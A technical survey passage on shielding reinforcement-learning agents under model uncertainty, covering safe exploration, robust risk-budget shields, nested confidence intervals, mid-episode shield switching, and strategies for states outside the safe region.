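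Intersection keeps the set of safe options from shrinking but does not make it grow. To expand the set, SafeOpt starts from at least one option known to be safe and assumes a limit L on how quickly results can change from one option to another. Suppose an option is safe if its result is at least 0.4, L is 0.5, and the lower bound on a tested option's result is 0.7. Every option within a distance of 0.6 is then safe, because its result is at least 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Testing those options can show that others further away are safe too.

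Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The robot has no safe intermediate options from which to learn whether the bridge is safe, so a robust shield that starts without data never permits crossing it.

SafeOpt can try any safe option next, whereas a robot has to travel between places. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extended the method to movement. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. It adds a state to the safe set only if three conditions hold:

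1. The lower bounds show that the state meets the safety threshold.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the previous safe set.
3. The agent can return from it to the previous safe set through states that also meet the threshold.

The third condition keeps the agent out of a crater that is harmless inside but impossible to leave. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

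Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe move. This supports the method of exploration more than the guarantee, because they did not intersect the intervals and they aimed for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. Their margin was about 1.4 standard deviations. With a 5% chance of error, the formula in their theorem would require a margin of hundreds of standard deviations by the end of the run, and the rover would hardly have moved.

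### A robust shield for random environments

SafeMDP assumes that an action always leads to the same next state. The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allows random outcomes and enforces a limit on the probability of a violation over a whole episode. It works as follows:

1. A program samples every action in every state in a simulator.
2. From the samples, it computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each transition, dividing the error so that all the intervals are correct with 95% confidence.
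3. It computes a certificate β, an upper bound on the unavoidable risk in each state under the worst probabilities in the intervals. If β in the starting state exceeds the violation limit, the data are not yet good enough to build the shield.
4. The agent begins each episode with a violation budget equal to the limit.
5. At every step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a budget to each possible next state. A state's budget must lie between its β and 1.
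6. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget.

This shield is sound because an unsafe state has a β of 1, so its budget is always 1, and because the expected budget never rises as long as the true probabilities lie in the intervals. The probability of reaching an unsafe state therefore cannot exceed the initial budget. The agent also always has a permitted action, because in every state some action has a worst-case expected β no higher than the state's own β. The agent can take that action and assign each next state its β as a budget.

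The shield counts each crossing of the bridge at the highest risk in the interval, even if the true risk is lower. If more data lower that bound from 4% to 3%, a robot with a budget of 5% has about 2.1% left for the far bank instead of 1.0%.

Assigning budgets in advance also avoids Heck and colleagues' counterexample with two fatal actions and a 50% limit, because the agent has to declare its plan before a random transition takes it to one of two states. It can assign a budget of 100% to one state and 0% to the other, which averages 50%, but it cannot assign 100% to both.

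Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield permits every policy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals, provided that β is the lowest possible certificate. A looser certificate can lower the return of the best permitted policy. Suppose the limit is 5%, β is 1% in the starting state, and β is up to one percentage point too high elsewhere. If no total return exceeds B in absolute value, their theorem guarantees only that the best permitted policy's return is within 0.4 · B of the best safe policy's return.

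They tested the shield on two versions of each of three environments: Media Streaming, Color Bomb Gridworld and Pacman. The program took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the program could build them. As the number of samples increased, the agent's reward rose towards what it earned with the true model. For a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield.

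Shields based on point estimates often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently broke the limit. The measurements are rough because each test used only 15 episodes and each setting had only three runs. A policy that violates the requirement in 10% of episodes has about a one in five chance of showing no violations in 15 episodes. The main evidence for the robust shield's safety is therefore the proof.

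One version of the shield also learns which transitions exist. For this, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, such as 1%. If the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 99%, less than 1% remains, so the program can rule out any other outcome. In a model with 100 states and 4 actions, an action that always leads to the same state needs about 1,420 trials to pass this test. Under such an assumption, the robot could eventually conclude from enough dry days that the road never floods.

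All of these data come from a simulator in which the program can place the agent in any state. Sampling each of 4 actions 20,000 times in each of 400 states takes 32 million trials, some of them fatal, so a real robot could not collect the data this way. The program also computes the shield only once, before training, so no action is withdrawn later. To use the shield in a learning loop, a designer would have to nest the intervals.

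### Why an old certificate survives

With nested sets, the certificate does not have to be recomputed after an update. The condition on β in every state that is not unsafe is

min over actions a, max over T in the uncertainty set for (s, a), of Σ T(s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

The left side contains a maximum over the uncertainty set. Removing probabilities from the set cannot raise this maximum, so an action that met the condition before the update still meets it. The old β therefore remains a certificate for every smaller set.

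In the earlier icy-path example, the intervals were 2% to 10% for a fall and 10% to 30% for the icy path, and the worst case was 16%. A β of 16% therefore satisfies the condition for the state where the agent takes this action. The table shows two possible updates, with β still at 20% on the icy path.

| Interval for a fall | Interval for the icy path | Worst case | Is a β of 16% still valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
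| 3% to 8% | 12% to 28% | 13.6% | yes |
| 4% to 12% | 12% to 28% | 17.6% | not by this action |

In the second row, the interval for a fall is narrower in relative terms but extends beyond the old one, so the sets are not nested.

When the sets shrink, the worst-case average that the shield compares with the current budget cannot rise, so the shield still accepts every choice it accepted before in the same state with the same budget. A program that computes a new certificate can preserve this property by keeping the lower of the old and new values in each state. The result is still a certificate, because lowering values in the average cannot raise it. The minimum β for each state then cannot rise, so the agent keeps every option it had and may gain more.

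### Nesting without probabilities

In the system of Sağlam and colleagues, each drive gives a range for the car's end point, and the program keeps only the values common to all the ranges. The resulting sets are therefore nested without a separate intersection step. A control policy that wins from some state still wins from there after every update.

The program treats its limits on noise and on how quickly the end point can change with the starting point as certain, so it has no chance of error to divide among updates. Setting either limit too high only slows learning, but setting one too low can lead to a false guarantee. For example, if the program assumes that noise shifts the end point by at most 0.1 metres, and two drives from the same place end at 3.0 and 3.3 metres, the first drive puts the noise-free end point between 2.9 and 3.1, and the second puts it between 3.2 and 3.4. No value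 fits both, so the assumption must be wrong. If the second drive had ended at 3.18 metres, the ranges would overlap between 3.08 and 3.1, and the program would treat the conflicting data as a very precise measurement.

### The price of permanent permission

Nesting does not prevent withdrawals under a relative threshold or a fallback rule. A designer who wants no withdrawals therefore has to use an absolute limit and make sure the agent always has an action within it. SafeOpt and SafeMDP do this with their initial safe sets, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do it by requiring a low enough β in the starting state.

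A nested interval also cannot recover from an early mistake. Suppose the true risk on the bridge is 6%, but the robot gets through its first 100 crossings without a fall, as about one robot in 500 would. An ordinary 95% Clopper–Pearson interval then has an upper bound of 3.6%, and the shield permits the bridge. If the robot falls at the expected rate from then on, a shield using only the latest interval would withdraw the bridge after the second fall. The running intersection keeps the old bound of 3.6%, so the bridge stays open. The lower bound of the latest interval passes 3.6% only after about 36 falls, and then no value fits all the intervals.

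Dividing the error among 40 updates would have prevented this mistake, because the first upper bound would have been 7.1%. Dividing the error makes such mistakes rarer, but they still can't be reversed.

An empty intersection means either that one of the intervals missed the true value, which should be rare, or that an assumption is wrong. For an action with several outcomes, the set can be empty even if no single interval is. For example, if the upper bounds are 4% for falling and 95% for getting across, the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Howard and colleagues describe a commercial system for testing website designs that deletes its data and starts again when the intersection is empty. They object that the estimate goes from very precise to almost worthless in one step. Such a reset would make a robust shield withdraw nearly every action at once.

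Conflicts usually arise because the environment has changed, and in that case nesting is dangerous. Suppose the robot has fallen 42 times in 2,100 crossings when the risk jumps from 2% to 10%. Using only the latest Hoeffding interval, the shield would withdraw the bridge after about a dozen more crossings, because the interval's upper bound was already close to 5%. With nested intervals, the upper bound stays at 4.96% until the intersection becomes empty, which takes about 3,200 more crossings and 320 more falls. Howard and colleagues recommend not intersecting the intervals when the estimated quantity may drift.

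A program can find the conflict much sooner if it compares the nested bound with only recent data. After the jump, the robot falls about 20 times in its next 200 crossings. If the risk were no higher than 4.96%, that many falls would occur in fewer than one in 300 batches of 200 crossings. The program could then delete the old bounds for the bridge action alone and withdraw that action, while keeping the nested bounds for other actions. Repeated tests also produce false alarms, so a shield that can respond to change has to withdraw some actions that are still acceptable.

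## Does the safety guarantee survive a switch in mid-episode?

A safety guarantee does not always survive a switch in mid-episode. A shield's guarantee applies to an agent that has followed that shield since the start of the episode. After a switch, the agent may be in a state that the new shield would have kept it out of, so the guarantee can fail even if each shield works on its own.

Suppose a robot starts at a junction and can shelter from a storm in a cabin or a cave. Once inside, it has to stay there. The fourth state, a flood, is unsafe.

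| State | Action | Next states in the old model | Next states in the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | go to the cabin | cabin | cabin |
| Junction | go to the cave | cave | cave |
| Cabin | keep the hatch shut | cabin | cabin or flood |
| Cabin | open the hatch | flood | flood |
| Cave | wait | cave or flood | cave |

In reality, the cave stays dry, and so does the cabin as long as the hatch is shut. Each model includes every real danger plus one that does not exist, so both shields are sound. The old safe region is the junction and the cabin, and the old shield permits only the cabin. The new safe region is the junction and the cave, and the new shield permits only the cave. A robot that follows either shield for a whole episode avoids the flood.

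Now suppose the program switches shields while the robot is in the cabin. According to the new model, both actions there can lead to the flood, so the cabin is in the losing region. If the fallback rule permits every action in a losing state, the robot may open the hatch and let the flood in, even though the environment has not changed and neither model left out a danger. The program could learn such a model if it used only recent data and lost the evidence that a shut hatch keeps the water out.

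### When the shield rules out violations

For a shield that rules out violations altogether, a switch is safe if the agent's current state is in the new safe region and the new model includes every transition that can really occur. Within that region, the new shield permits only actions that keep the agent there, so how the agent reached its current state doesn't matter.

The program has to check that the state is inside the new region at the moment of the switch, not when it starts computing. Even the fastest update for the drone in wind took two minutes, and the drone could leave the region in that time.

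If the old safe region lies inside the new one, the program can switch shields at any moment without this check. As long as the old model was right, the old shield has kept the agent inside the old region, and therefore inside the new one. The new region contains the old one whenever an update only rules out transitions. In the storm example, neither region contains the other, so the check is still needed.

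Designers of predictive controllers face the same problem. At every step, such a controller plans several moves ahead, checks that the whole plan meets the constraints, carries out only the first move and then plans again. A controller is recursively feasible if a valid plan at one step guarantees one at the next, much as a shield should always have a safe action to permit. Updating the model between steps can break this property, because the rest of the old plan may violate the constraints under the new model.

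*Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) proves that if a plan that meets the constraints exists at the start, and each set of possible model parameters lies inside the previous one, then such a plan exists at every later step. The proof reuses the last plan by dropping the move just made and adding a default move at the end. The last plan met the constraints for every parameter in the old set, so the part that is reused also meets them for every parameter in the new one.

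The controller in *Robust MPC with recursive model update* uses the set of all parameters that fit the measurements to satisfy the constraints, and a single best estimate only to limit how strongly disturbances affect the system. A learning agent could similarly use nested sets for the shield and the latest estimates for its own planning.

Nesting is not always enough for nonlinear systems. Most controllers for them plan around a reference path computed from one parameter value, and changing that value moves the path. According to *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), most such methods therefore need restrictive extra assumptions, such as that the parameter set is always a ball or a cube. The paper gives a method that works without these assumptions.

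*Dual MPC for quasi-Linear Parameter Varying systems* (2026) instead restricts the learning, allowing its estimator to change the parameters only in ways that keep the previous plan feasible. A shield could similarly hold back an update until the agent's state lies in the new safe region. The agent would then always have a permitted action, but if the update reflected a real danger, the agent would be exposed to it until the update was applied.

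### When the limit covers a whole episode

Switching shields during an episode can push the episode's total risk over its limit even if the model never changes. Heck and colleagues prove this for a shield that at first permits only the safest actions. When the agent proposes another action, the program adds it to the permitted actions if the total risk would stay within the limit.

Their example has a 50% risk limit and two equally likely states, each with a fatal action. Suppose the agent always proposes the fatal action and the program updates the shield immediately. If the agent lands in the first state, the program calculates that allowing the fatal action there gives a total risk of 50%, because the agent reaches that state only half the time, so it allows the action. If the agent lands in the second state, the program allows the fatal action there for the same reason. The agent therefore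 always dies, even though every shield respects the 50% limit.

Updating only between episodes solves the problem. The shield blocks the fatal action during the first episode, and the program then allows it in the state the agent visited. From then on, the fatal action in the other state fails the check, because allowing both would bring the total risk to 100%.

Because of the delay, the shield blocks some acceptable actions the first time the agent proposes them, but Heck and colleagues found that this had little effect in most tests. In a slippery corridor with a 20% limit, the shield allowed 94% of the choices of an agent that ignored safety, while a shield built in advance from a million recorded steps allowed 97%. In a drone-delivery task, the figures were 54% and 66%.

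With a violation budget, the program can also switch shields during an episode. In the shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the agent divides its budget between the two states in advance, so it cannot plan to take both fatal actions. This restriction still holds after a switch if the new shield starts with the remaining budget.

The paper does not cover switches, but its proof can be extended to a switch that carries the budget over. The proof relies on the fact that the expected budget never rises as long as the true probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets. The switch leaves the budget unchanged, and the new shield keeps the expected budget from rising under the same condition, so the probability of a violation stays within the initial budget.

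The new shield must also permit at least one action in the current state s. The carried-over budget therefore has to be at least β(s), the new certificate's upper bound on the unavoidable risk in s. This always holds with nested sets, because the old shield kept the budget at or above the old β(s), and the new β(s) need not be higher.

This leaves the possibility that the sets are wrong. Let δ be the probability that at least one of the sets the program uses excludes the true probabilities. By the argument above, the probability of a violation while every set used so far is right is at most the violation limit. The probability of a violation after a wrong set has come into use is at most δ. Together, this gives

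P(violation) ≤ violation limit + δ

If the limit and δ are both 5%, the total risk is at most 10%. A designer who wants a total of 5% could set the limit to 4% and δ to 1%. The program may choose when to switch based on what has happened so far in the episode, because each step of the argument depends only on the current state and budget. The value of δ then has to hold however the program times its updates, as it does for a confidence sequence.

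Suppose the robot at the river starts with a risk budget of 5%, and the upper bound on its risk of falling is 4% per crossing. After one crossing, it has about 1% left. If new data then lower the bound to 3%, the budget stays at 1%, but the robot may cross again with a probability of about one in three instead of one in four. It does not get back the extra percentage point deducted for the first crossing under the old bound.

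Resetting the budget to 5% at every switch would break the guarantee. If the robot used up each new budget, ten switches would allow a risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, on top of any risk it took before the first switch.

### When the limit applies state by state

A shield that checks each state separately does not guarantee safety over the whole episode, so a switch has no such guarantee to break. Heck and colleagues give an example in which the agent passes three points. At each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of a violation. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 10% from every point, and either risky action alone raises it to 19%. A shield that permits up to twice the lowest risk, or 20%, allows both risky actions, but an agent that takes both has a violation with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

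They also prove that, for any limit and any relative threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where one permitted action breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 5%, the safest action has a risk of 5%, and another has a risk of 7%. The shield permits the second action because its risk is less than twice the lowest, and nothing the agent does afterwards can bring the total back to 5%.

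In one test, an agent managed a device's power supply under a 1% limit on the probability of a violation. With a shield that judged each state separately, the actual probability was 47.9%, the same as without a shield.

Brorholt and colleagues use a shield of this type. After a switch, the new shield applies its rule as if the episode had just begun, so the program has no budget to carry over. But the agent may be in a state where no action meets the limit under the new estimates, in which case the shield has to use its fallback rule.

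### Translating the shield's memory

Many shields keep a record of earlier events in the episode. The new shield needs the correct record when it takes over, or it may permit unsafe actions.

The shield for the water tank, for example, has to track how long the valve has been open. To enforce a minimum of three seconds, it only needs to distinguish one second, two seconds, and three or more. Suppose new tests show that the valve has to stay open for at least five seconds. A record of "three or more" could then mean three seconds or ten, so the shield has to assume three and keep the valve open for two more.

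The old shield allowed the valve to open at 93 litres, but five seconds of inflow could then raise the level to 103 litres and overflow the 100-litre tank. A careful translation can therefore show that the system is already outside the new safe region.

Translation is harder when the program learns the states themselves. In Tappler and colleagues' system, the learned model runs alongside the agent and tracks the current state from the agent's actions and observations. Relearning creates a new set of states, and an old state may have no counterpart among them.

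To switch in mid-episode, the program would have to find the current state in the new model by replaying the episode so far. In these models, a sequence of actions and observations leads to only one state, so the replay identifies that state if the new model contains every step. But a model learned only from earlier episodes may have no transition for something the agent has just observed for the first time, in which case the replay stops.

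Tappler and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the model only between episodes, when the new model can start from its initial state. Pranger and colleagues can replace their traffic-light shield at any time because the program can observe the whole state directly and so needs no memory.

### Waiting for a safe moment to switch

The simplest remedy is to switch between episodes, when the agent is in the starting state with its full budget and the program has no memory to translate. The starting state must still lie in the new safe region if the shield rules out violations, or have a β no greater than the limit if the shield enforces a total limit.

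During an episode, the program can keep the old shield until the agent enters a state in both safe regions. The old shield protects the agent until then, as long as the old model is still right. But the agent may never reach such a state. The robot in the cabin cannot return to the junction, the only state in both regions, so it has to follow the old shield for the rest of the episode. It stays dry but doesn't benefit from the update.

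A program can steer the system towards a suitable state instead of waiting for one. *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) describes how to compute a transition controller that is guaranteed to bring the system to a state where the change is correct. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) extends this method to drones whose missions change during flight.

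The new controller takes over as soon as the operator requests the change, but it does not have to adopt the new requirements at once. It works as follows:

1. A translation table gives the new controller a starting state for every state the old controller could be in. A second table does the same for the model of the environment.
2. The new controller keeps meeting the old requirements until it announces that they have ended.
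3. It reconfigures the system if necessary, for example by loading new image-processing software.
4. It announces the start of the new requirements and meets them from then on.

It must eventually complete all these changes, but it can choose their order and timing. The designer can restrict this choice with a transition rule, such as one that requires the old or the new requirements to apply at every moment.

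In one example from Zudaire and colleagues, a drone carries packages between three places and must never fly empty because it needs a minimum weight. While it is in the air, the operators add a fourth place and change the deliveries. The computed controller can handle the change wherever the drone is when they request it. At one position between two of the places, the controller delays the update because of the weight rule.

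Zudaire and colleagues apply the method to missions, but a similar computation would work for a shield. It would start with the states that lie in both safe regions, then add every state in the old region that has an action leading only to states already in the set, repeating this step until there are no more to add. From any state in the final set, the agent can reach the overlap while staying in the old region.

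Suppose the old region covers aisles 1 to 5 of a warehouse and the new one covers aisles 3 to 8. A robot in aisle 1 that can reliably move one aisle to the right reaches the overlap in two moves. If any move might slip and leave the robot where it is, the computation cannot guarantee that it ever arrives, because a safety game allows for an endless run of slips. If the probability of slipping is fixed and below 1, such a run has probability zero, so a probabilistic model would allow the robot to try.

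In *Live Synthesis*, Finkbeiner, Klein and Metzger (2021) study the obligations that an old system leaves to its replacement. In one example, a program gives clients access to a shared resource and has to answer every request. If a request arrives just before an update, the new program has to answer it. Similarly, if a valve has to stay open for three seconds and opened one second before the update, the new program has to keep it open for two more.

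Finkbeiner and colleagues track these obligations with a finite-state monitor. It keeps only the information the next system needs, so the program does not have to store the whole history. They then search for a new system that meets both its own requirements and the remaining obligations. The search can cover one known history or every moment when the update might happen.

Of the 21 updates tested, 17 could be made at any moment. The other four worked only from some of the monitor's states. For example, adding a third client to one version of the resource-sharing program worked from 6 of 11 states, and one update to the receiver in a communication protocol worked from 3 of 9. The resource-sharing update failed when an old obligation forced the new system to grant access, while its own requirements forbade any grant without a new request.

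Making an update safe to apply at any moment took little extra time in these tests. The slowest case took 17.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 seconds for computing the new system without regard to the old one. But the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the requirements, as it does for computing such a system from scratch.

### Endless tasks and refuted shields

Each remedy depends on a later reset, the old shield, or nesting, so some fail in tasks that never reset or when new evidence shows the old shield was wrong.

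| Remedy | If the task never resets | If evidence has refuted the old shield |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between episodes | there is never a chance to switch | the agent has no guarantee until the reset |
| Wait for a state in both safe regions | works if the agent happens to enter one | the agent has no guarantee while it waits |
| Steer towards such a state | works if the agent can be sure of reaching one | the agent has no guarantee on the way |
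| Switch at any moment with nested sets | works | does not apply, because the corrected set is not inside the old one |

In an endless task, a log for replaying the episode grows without limit, so the designer needs a compact record like Finkbeiner and colleagues' monitor. Once the robot at the river has used up a lifetime risk budget of 5%, it has to keep to the road forever. The designer could instead set a limit of 5% per day, but that would allow a total risk of about 40% over ten days.

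If the old model was wrong, the remaining risk budget is wrong too. Suppose the limit for the whole episode is 5%, and the program counted the first crossing as a 4% risk but then learns that the true risk was 10%. The program still shows about 1% left, but the crossing already took twice the allowed risk, so carrying over that 1% cannot restore the original limit.

When evidence refutes a shield that was meant to rule out violations, waiting to replace it prolongs the danger. If the current state lies in the new shield's safe region, the program should switch immediately, because the new guarantee does not depend on the old model. If the state lies outside that region, neither shield can guarantee the agent's safety.

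## What can be done when the agent is outside the new safe region?

The agent can often still avoid a violation, and a shield can improve its chances by ranking the available actions instead of permitting all of them. In a safety game, being outside the safe region means only that the environment could force a violation if every outcome went against the agent. In a probabilistic model, it means only that even the safest action has a worst-case risk above the limit.

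In *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States*, Faella (2008) gives two reasons why an agent may survive from a losing state. The environment is often not an opponent, so its moves may be random or even helpful. The model may also include moves that the real environment cannot make, such as the flood that threatened the robot in its cabin while the hatch was shut.

Choosing when to switch prevents some of these situations, but a robot that runs into an unknown danger may already be outside the region when the program detects the danger.

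### Real danger or too little data

Brorholt and colleagues point out that a shield treats an action with a known high risk in the same way as one with too little data to judge. The intervals do contain the difference. Suppose the limit is 5% and the agent has two routes:

| Route | Lowest possible risk | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 6% | 10% |
| Little used | 1% | 40% |

The familiar route exceeds the limit even with the most favourable probabilities, so more data will not make it acceptable. The little-used route may be within the limit. A shield built on point estimates cannot distinguish these cases because it has only one number per route.

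An agent that has to choose now should take the familiar route, where its risk is at most 10%. Over thousands of episodes, it may be better to test the other route. If that route's true risk is 40%, ten trials will cause about four violations, compared with about one on the familiar route, and four violations are strong evidence against it. If its true risk is 4%, every later trip on it is safer. Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how bad a violation is.

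### Permitting only the safest actions

The simplest response is to permit only the action with the lowest worst-case risk. The agent's total risk is then at most the worst-case risk of the state where it started, provided that the intervals are correct, the shield has no horizon, and the agent keeps to this rule. This guarantee is weaker than the original limit. The rule also leaves no room for exploration, and it needs probabilities because a plain safety game labels every action in a losing state as unsafe and does not rank them.

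Permitting every action within a margin κ of the safest gives the agent more choice, but it can raise the bound on risk by up to n times κ over n steps. With a margin of one percentage point, 20 steps could add 20 points.

In experiments by Brorholt and colleagues, the robust and MAP shields relied mainly on this fallback until the first update. The optimistic shields mainly applied the 5% limit from the start, because they rated almost every action as safe.

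In the aircraft environment, the fallback stayed in use and kept the agent on a familiar but risky route. The agent earned slightly more reward than it did under a shield computed from the true model, because it behaved slightly less safely. None of the 21 configurations varied κ, so the experiments do not show whether a wider margin would have let the agent leave that route or only added risk.

### Counting the surprises a state can absorb

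Sometimes the program has no useful probabilities, for example because it has recorded an event only once. *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances* (Dallal, Neider and Tabuada, 2016) addresses this case by treating some transitions as disturbances, which are rare events that the environment cannot cause at will. One example, from *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann, 2019), is a robot arm failing to grab an object.

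A state has resilience k if the controller can stay safe through any k − 1 disturbances but not through k. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) show how to compute this number for many kinds of game in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*. For a safety game, the method works as follows:

1. Solve the game without disturbances and give every losing state resilience 0.
2. Give resilience 1 to any remaining state where a disturbance can lead to a state with resilience 0.
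3. Also give resilience 1 to any remaining state from which the environment can force the agent into one of those states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for resilience 2, 3 and so on, until no more states qualify.

States that still have no number when the program finishes can withstand arbitrarily many disturbances. The program solves at most about as many games as there are states.

Consider the robot on three slippery tiles again. If the environment controls the slips, tiles 2 and 3 are both losing, and the safety game gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the program treats slips as disturbances instead, the two tiles differ:

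| Tile | In the ordinary safety game | Slips it can absorb | Resilience | Risk if 1% of moves to the left slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | any number | unlimited | 0% |
| 2 | losing | one | 2 | 0.01% |
| 3 | losing | none | 1 | 1% |

The robot can slip from tile 2 onto tile 3 and still walk back, but another slip from tile 3 is fatal. A shield that permits only the actions with the most resilient outcomes would therefore send the robot left from both tiles.

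The ranking also works when the ordinary safe region is empty. If the robot can slide from tile 1 to tile 2 while waiting, all three tiles are losing in the ordinary game, but their resilience values are 3, 2 and 1.

Resilience counts all disturbances equally, which can be misleading. A route where a fall takes two slips, each with a probability of 30%, has a 9% risk of a fall. Resilience still ranks it above a route where a fall takes only one slip, with a probability of 1%. Once the program has enough data to estimate these probabilities, it should compare risks instead.

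### Making the best of a losing state

Resilience does not help the controller choose among states from which the environment can force a violation without any disturbance, because all of these states have resilience 0. Neider and colleagues give an example in which the controller must choose between two such states. A lucky disturbance could bring it back to safety from one of them, but nothing could from the other. A strategy with the best possible resilience may choose either.

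Faella's best-effort strategies do make this distinction. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well against every behaviour of the environment, from every starting state, and better in at least one case. A strategy is admissible if no other dominates it. Faella proves that this is equivalent to two conditions:

- Whenever the controller can still guarantee success, the strategy does so.
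- Whenever success is still possible with the environment's help, the strategy keeps it possible.

In a losing state, a shield based on this idea would block any action after which the agent could not stay safe even with the best luck. In the cabin, opening the hatch always lets the flood in, while keeping it shut might not. The shield would therefore only allow the robot to keep the hatch shut, and the robot would stay dry.

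Finding best-effort strategies has the same time complexity as finding ordinary winning ones, according to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014).

But admissibility rules out very little. On tile 2, even going right, towards the drop, is admissible, because the robot might never slip after going right, whereas it might have slipped twice after going left. To rule out going right, the program needs some assumption about which outcomes are likely. Faella also considers treating all outcomes as equally likely, which gives a risk of one third for going left and two thirds for going right. And if no outcome can save the agent, admissibility gives no guidance. In *Admissibility Over Winning* (2024), a study of robot planning, every action in the losing region is part of some admissible strategy.

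### Withstanding part of the disturbance

For vehicles, Liu, Chen and colleagues use a finer scale in *Opportunistic Safety Outside the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set*, grading each state by α, the largest share of the disturbance range that a controller can withstand there. In their car-following example, the acceleration of the car in front can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If α is 0.6, the car behind can stay safe as long as the acceleration of the car in front stays within some range 60% as wide, such as −0.2 to 1, which excludes hard braking.

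Inside the safe region, α is 1 and the controller gives the usual guarantee. Outside it, the controller chooses an action that withstands the largest possible share. A single computation covers every value of α by treating α as an extra dimension of the state. This slows preparation but leaves the run-time work about the same. The method assumes a linear system.

Liu and colleagues tested the method from 10,000 starting states outside the safe region, divided into ten bands by their value of α. In each run, the car in front accelerated at random for 500 steps. They compared the method with two other controllers. One was an ordinary safety controller, which has no rule outside the region and hands over to the normal driving controller. The other tries to delay a worst-case violation for as long as possible. In every band, the new method kept more runs safe and went longer on average before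 the first violation. When the car in front used an acceleration range 5% wider than the controllers assumed, only the new method kept any runs safe to the end.

A shield that already stores the distance to a violation for each losing state could easily use a rule of delaying the violation. The car-following results suggest that this rule is a poor choice when the environment is not hostile, because it is based only on the worst sequence of events.

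### Following a backup plan

A program can also prepare a way back before the agent needs it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use a simple backup controller and a set of states that this controller never leaves. Before each action, the program checks whether the backup controller could return to that set within N steps after the action, without a violation on the way. If not, the backup controller takes over immediately and follows the plan established by the check before the previous action.

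This is a form of model predictive shielding, which checks for a way back during operation instead of computing the whole safe region in advance. Earlier versions mostly assumed a known, deterministic environment. One version for random environments checked each plan by simulating it many times with a known model, which becomes impractical when the permitted risk is small. Limiting the total risk to 1% over 1,000 steps requires an error probability of at most 0.001% per check. Confirming that by simulation with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

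Goodall and Belardinelli instead learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process and calculate the spread of its predictions directly. They prove that the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the risks permitted at each step, if the learned model is well calibrated and the agent starts in the backup controller's set. In their continuous-control tasks, they report no violations and higher rewards than several other safe learning methods. A larger N makes the shield less strict, because the backup controller has more time to return, but takes more computing time.

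The guarantee depends on the backup controller and its set, which the designer must supply. If new data show that the controller can leave the set, the plan is no longer reliable. A program could detect this after an update by storing the transitions that each plan relies on and checking whether any observation contradicts them. In the cabin, the old plan was to keep the hatch shut. The new model includes a flood there only because the program lost some evidence. No observation has contradicted the plan, so the robot should follow it.

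Other work on backup controllers deals with inaccurate predictions and slow recovery. *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the disturbance during operation and uses the estimate to correct the predicted course of the backup plan. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) adds a deadline for recovery, because many backup designs guarantee only that the system will recover eventually.

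### Handing control back

A shield that overrides the agent needs a rule for when to stop. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed one in *Shield Synthesis*, for systems such as traffic-light controllers. After a wrong command, their shield may override the controller for at most k consecutive steps. The shield corrects the command before a violation happens, so "recovery" here means returning control to the controller. If the controller makes a second error during these k steps, the shield switches to a fail-safe mode, which enforces the safety rules but is no longer designed to stay close to the controller's commands.

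For some systems, no such k exists. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) describes a drone that must leave a restricted zone within two steps. The planner tells it to stay, so the shield sends it to a waypoint outside. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone were still in the zone, and some of them are for waypoints that the drone cannot reach directly from its real position. The shield has to override those too, possibly forever.

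Humphrey and colleagues' shield is guaranteed to return control within a fixed number of steps wherever possible. Otherwise, it chooses the correction that could end soonest if the planner's next commands are favourable. It can also recover from further errors during a correction.

An agent that chooses each action from its current state does not have this problem. If an agent instead follows a route planned in advance, the program should make it plan again after an override.

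### Stopping or asking for help

If the agent can stop at any time and is safe once it has stopped, no state is losing. The designer can include stopping as an action in the model, so that the shield always has an action to permit. This guarantee holds only if stopping is safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot. In one system for drones, the recovery policy is to switch off the rotors and open a parachute. This ends the mission, and its safety depends on what is below.

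Humphrey and colleagues mention a controller that calls a human operator early enough for the operator to respond before a violation. An agent that is already outside the safe region may not have that much time, so the program should call when the agent gets close to the boundary. The agent still needs another rule to follow while it waits.

### Keeping further away while the model is wrong

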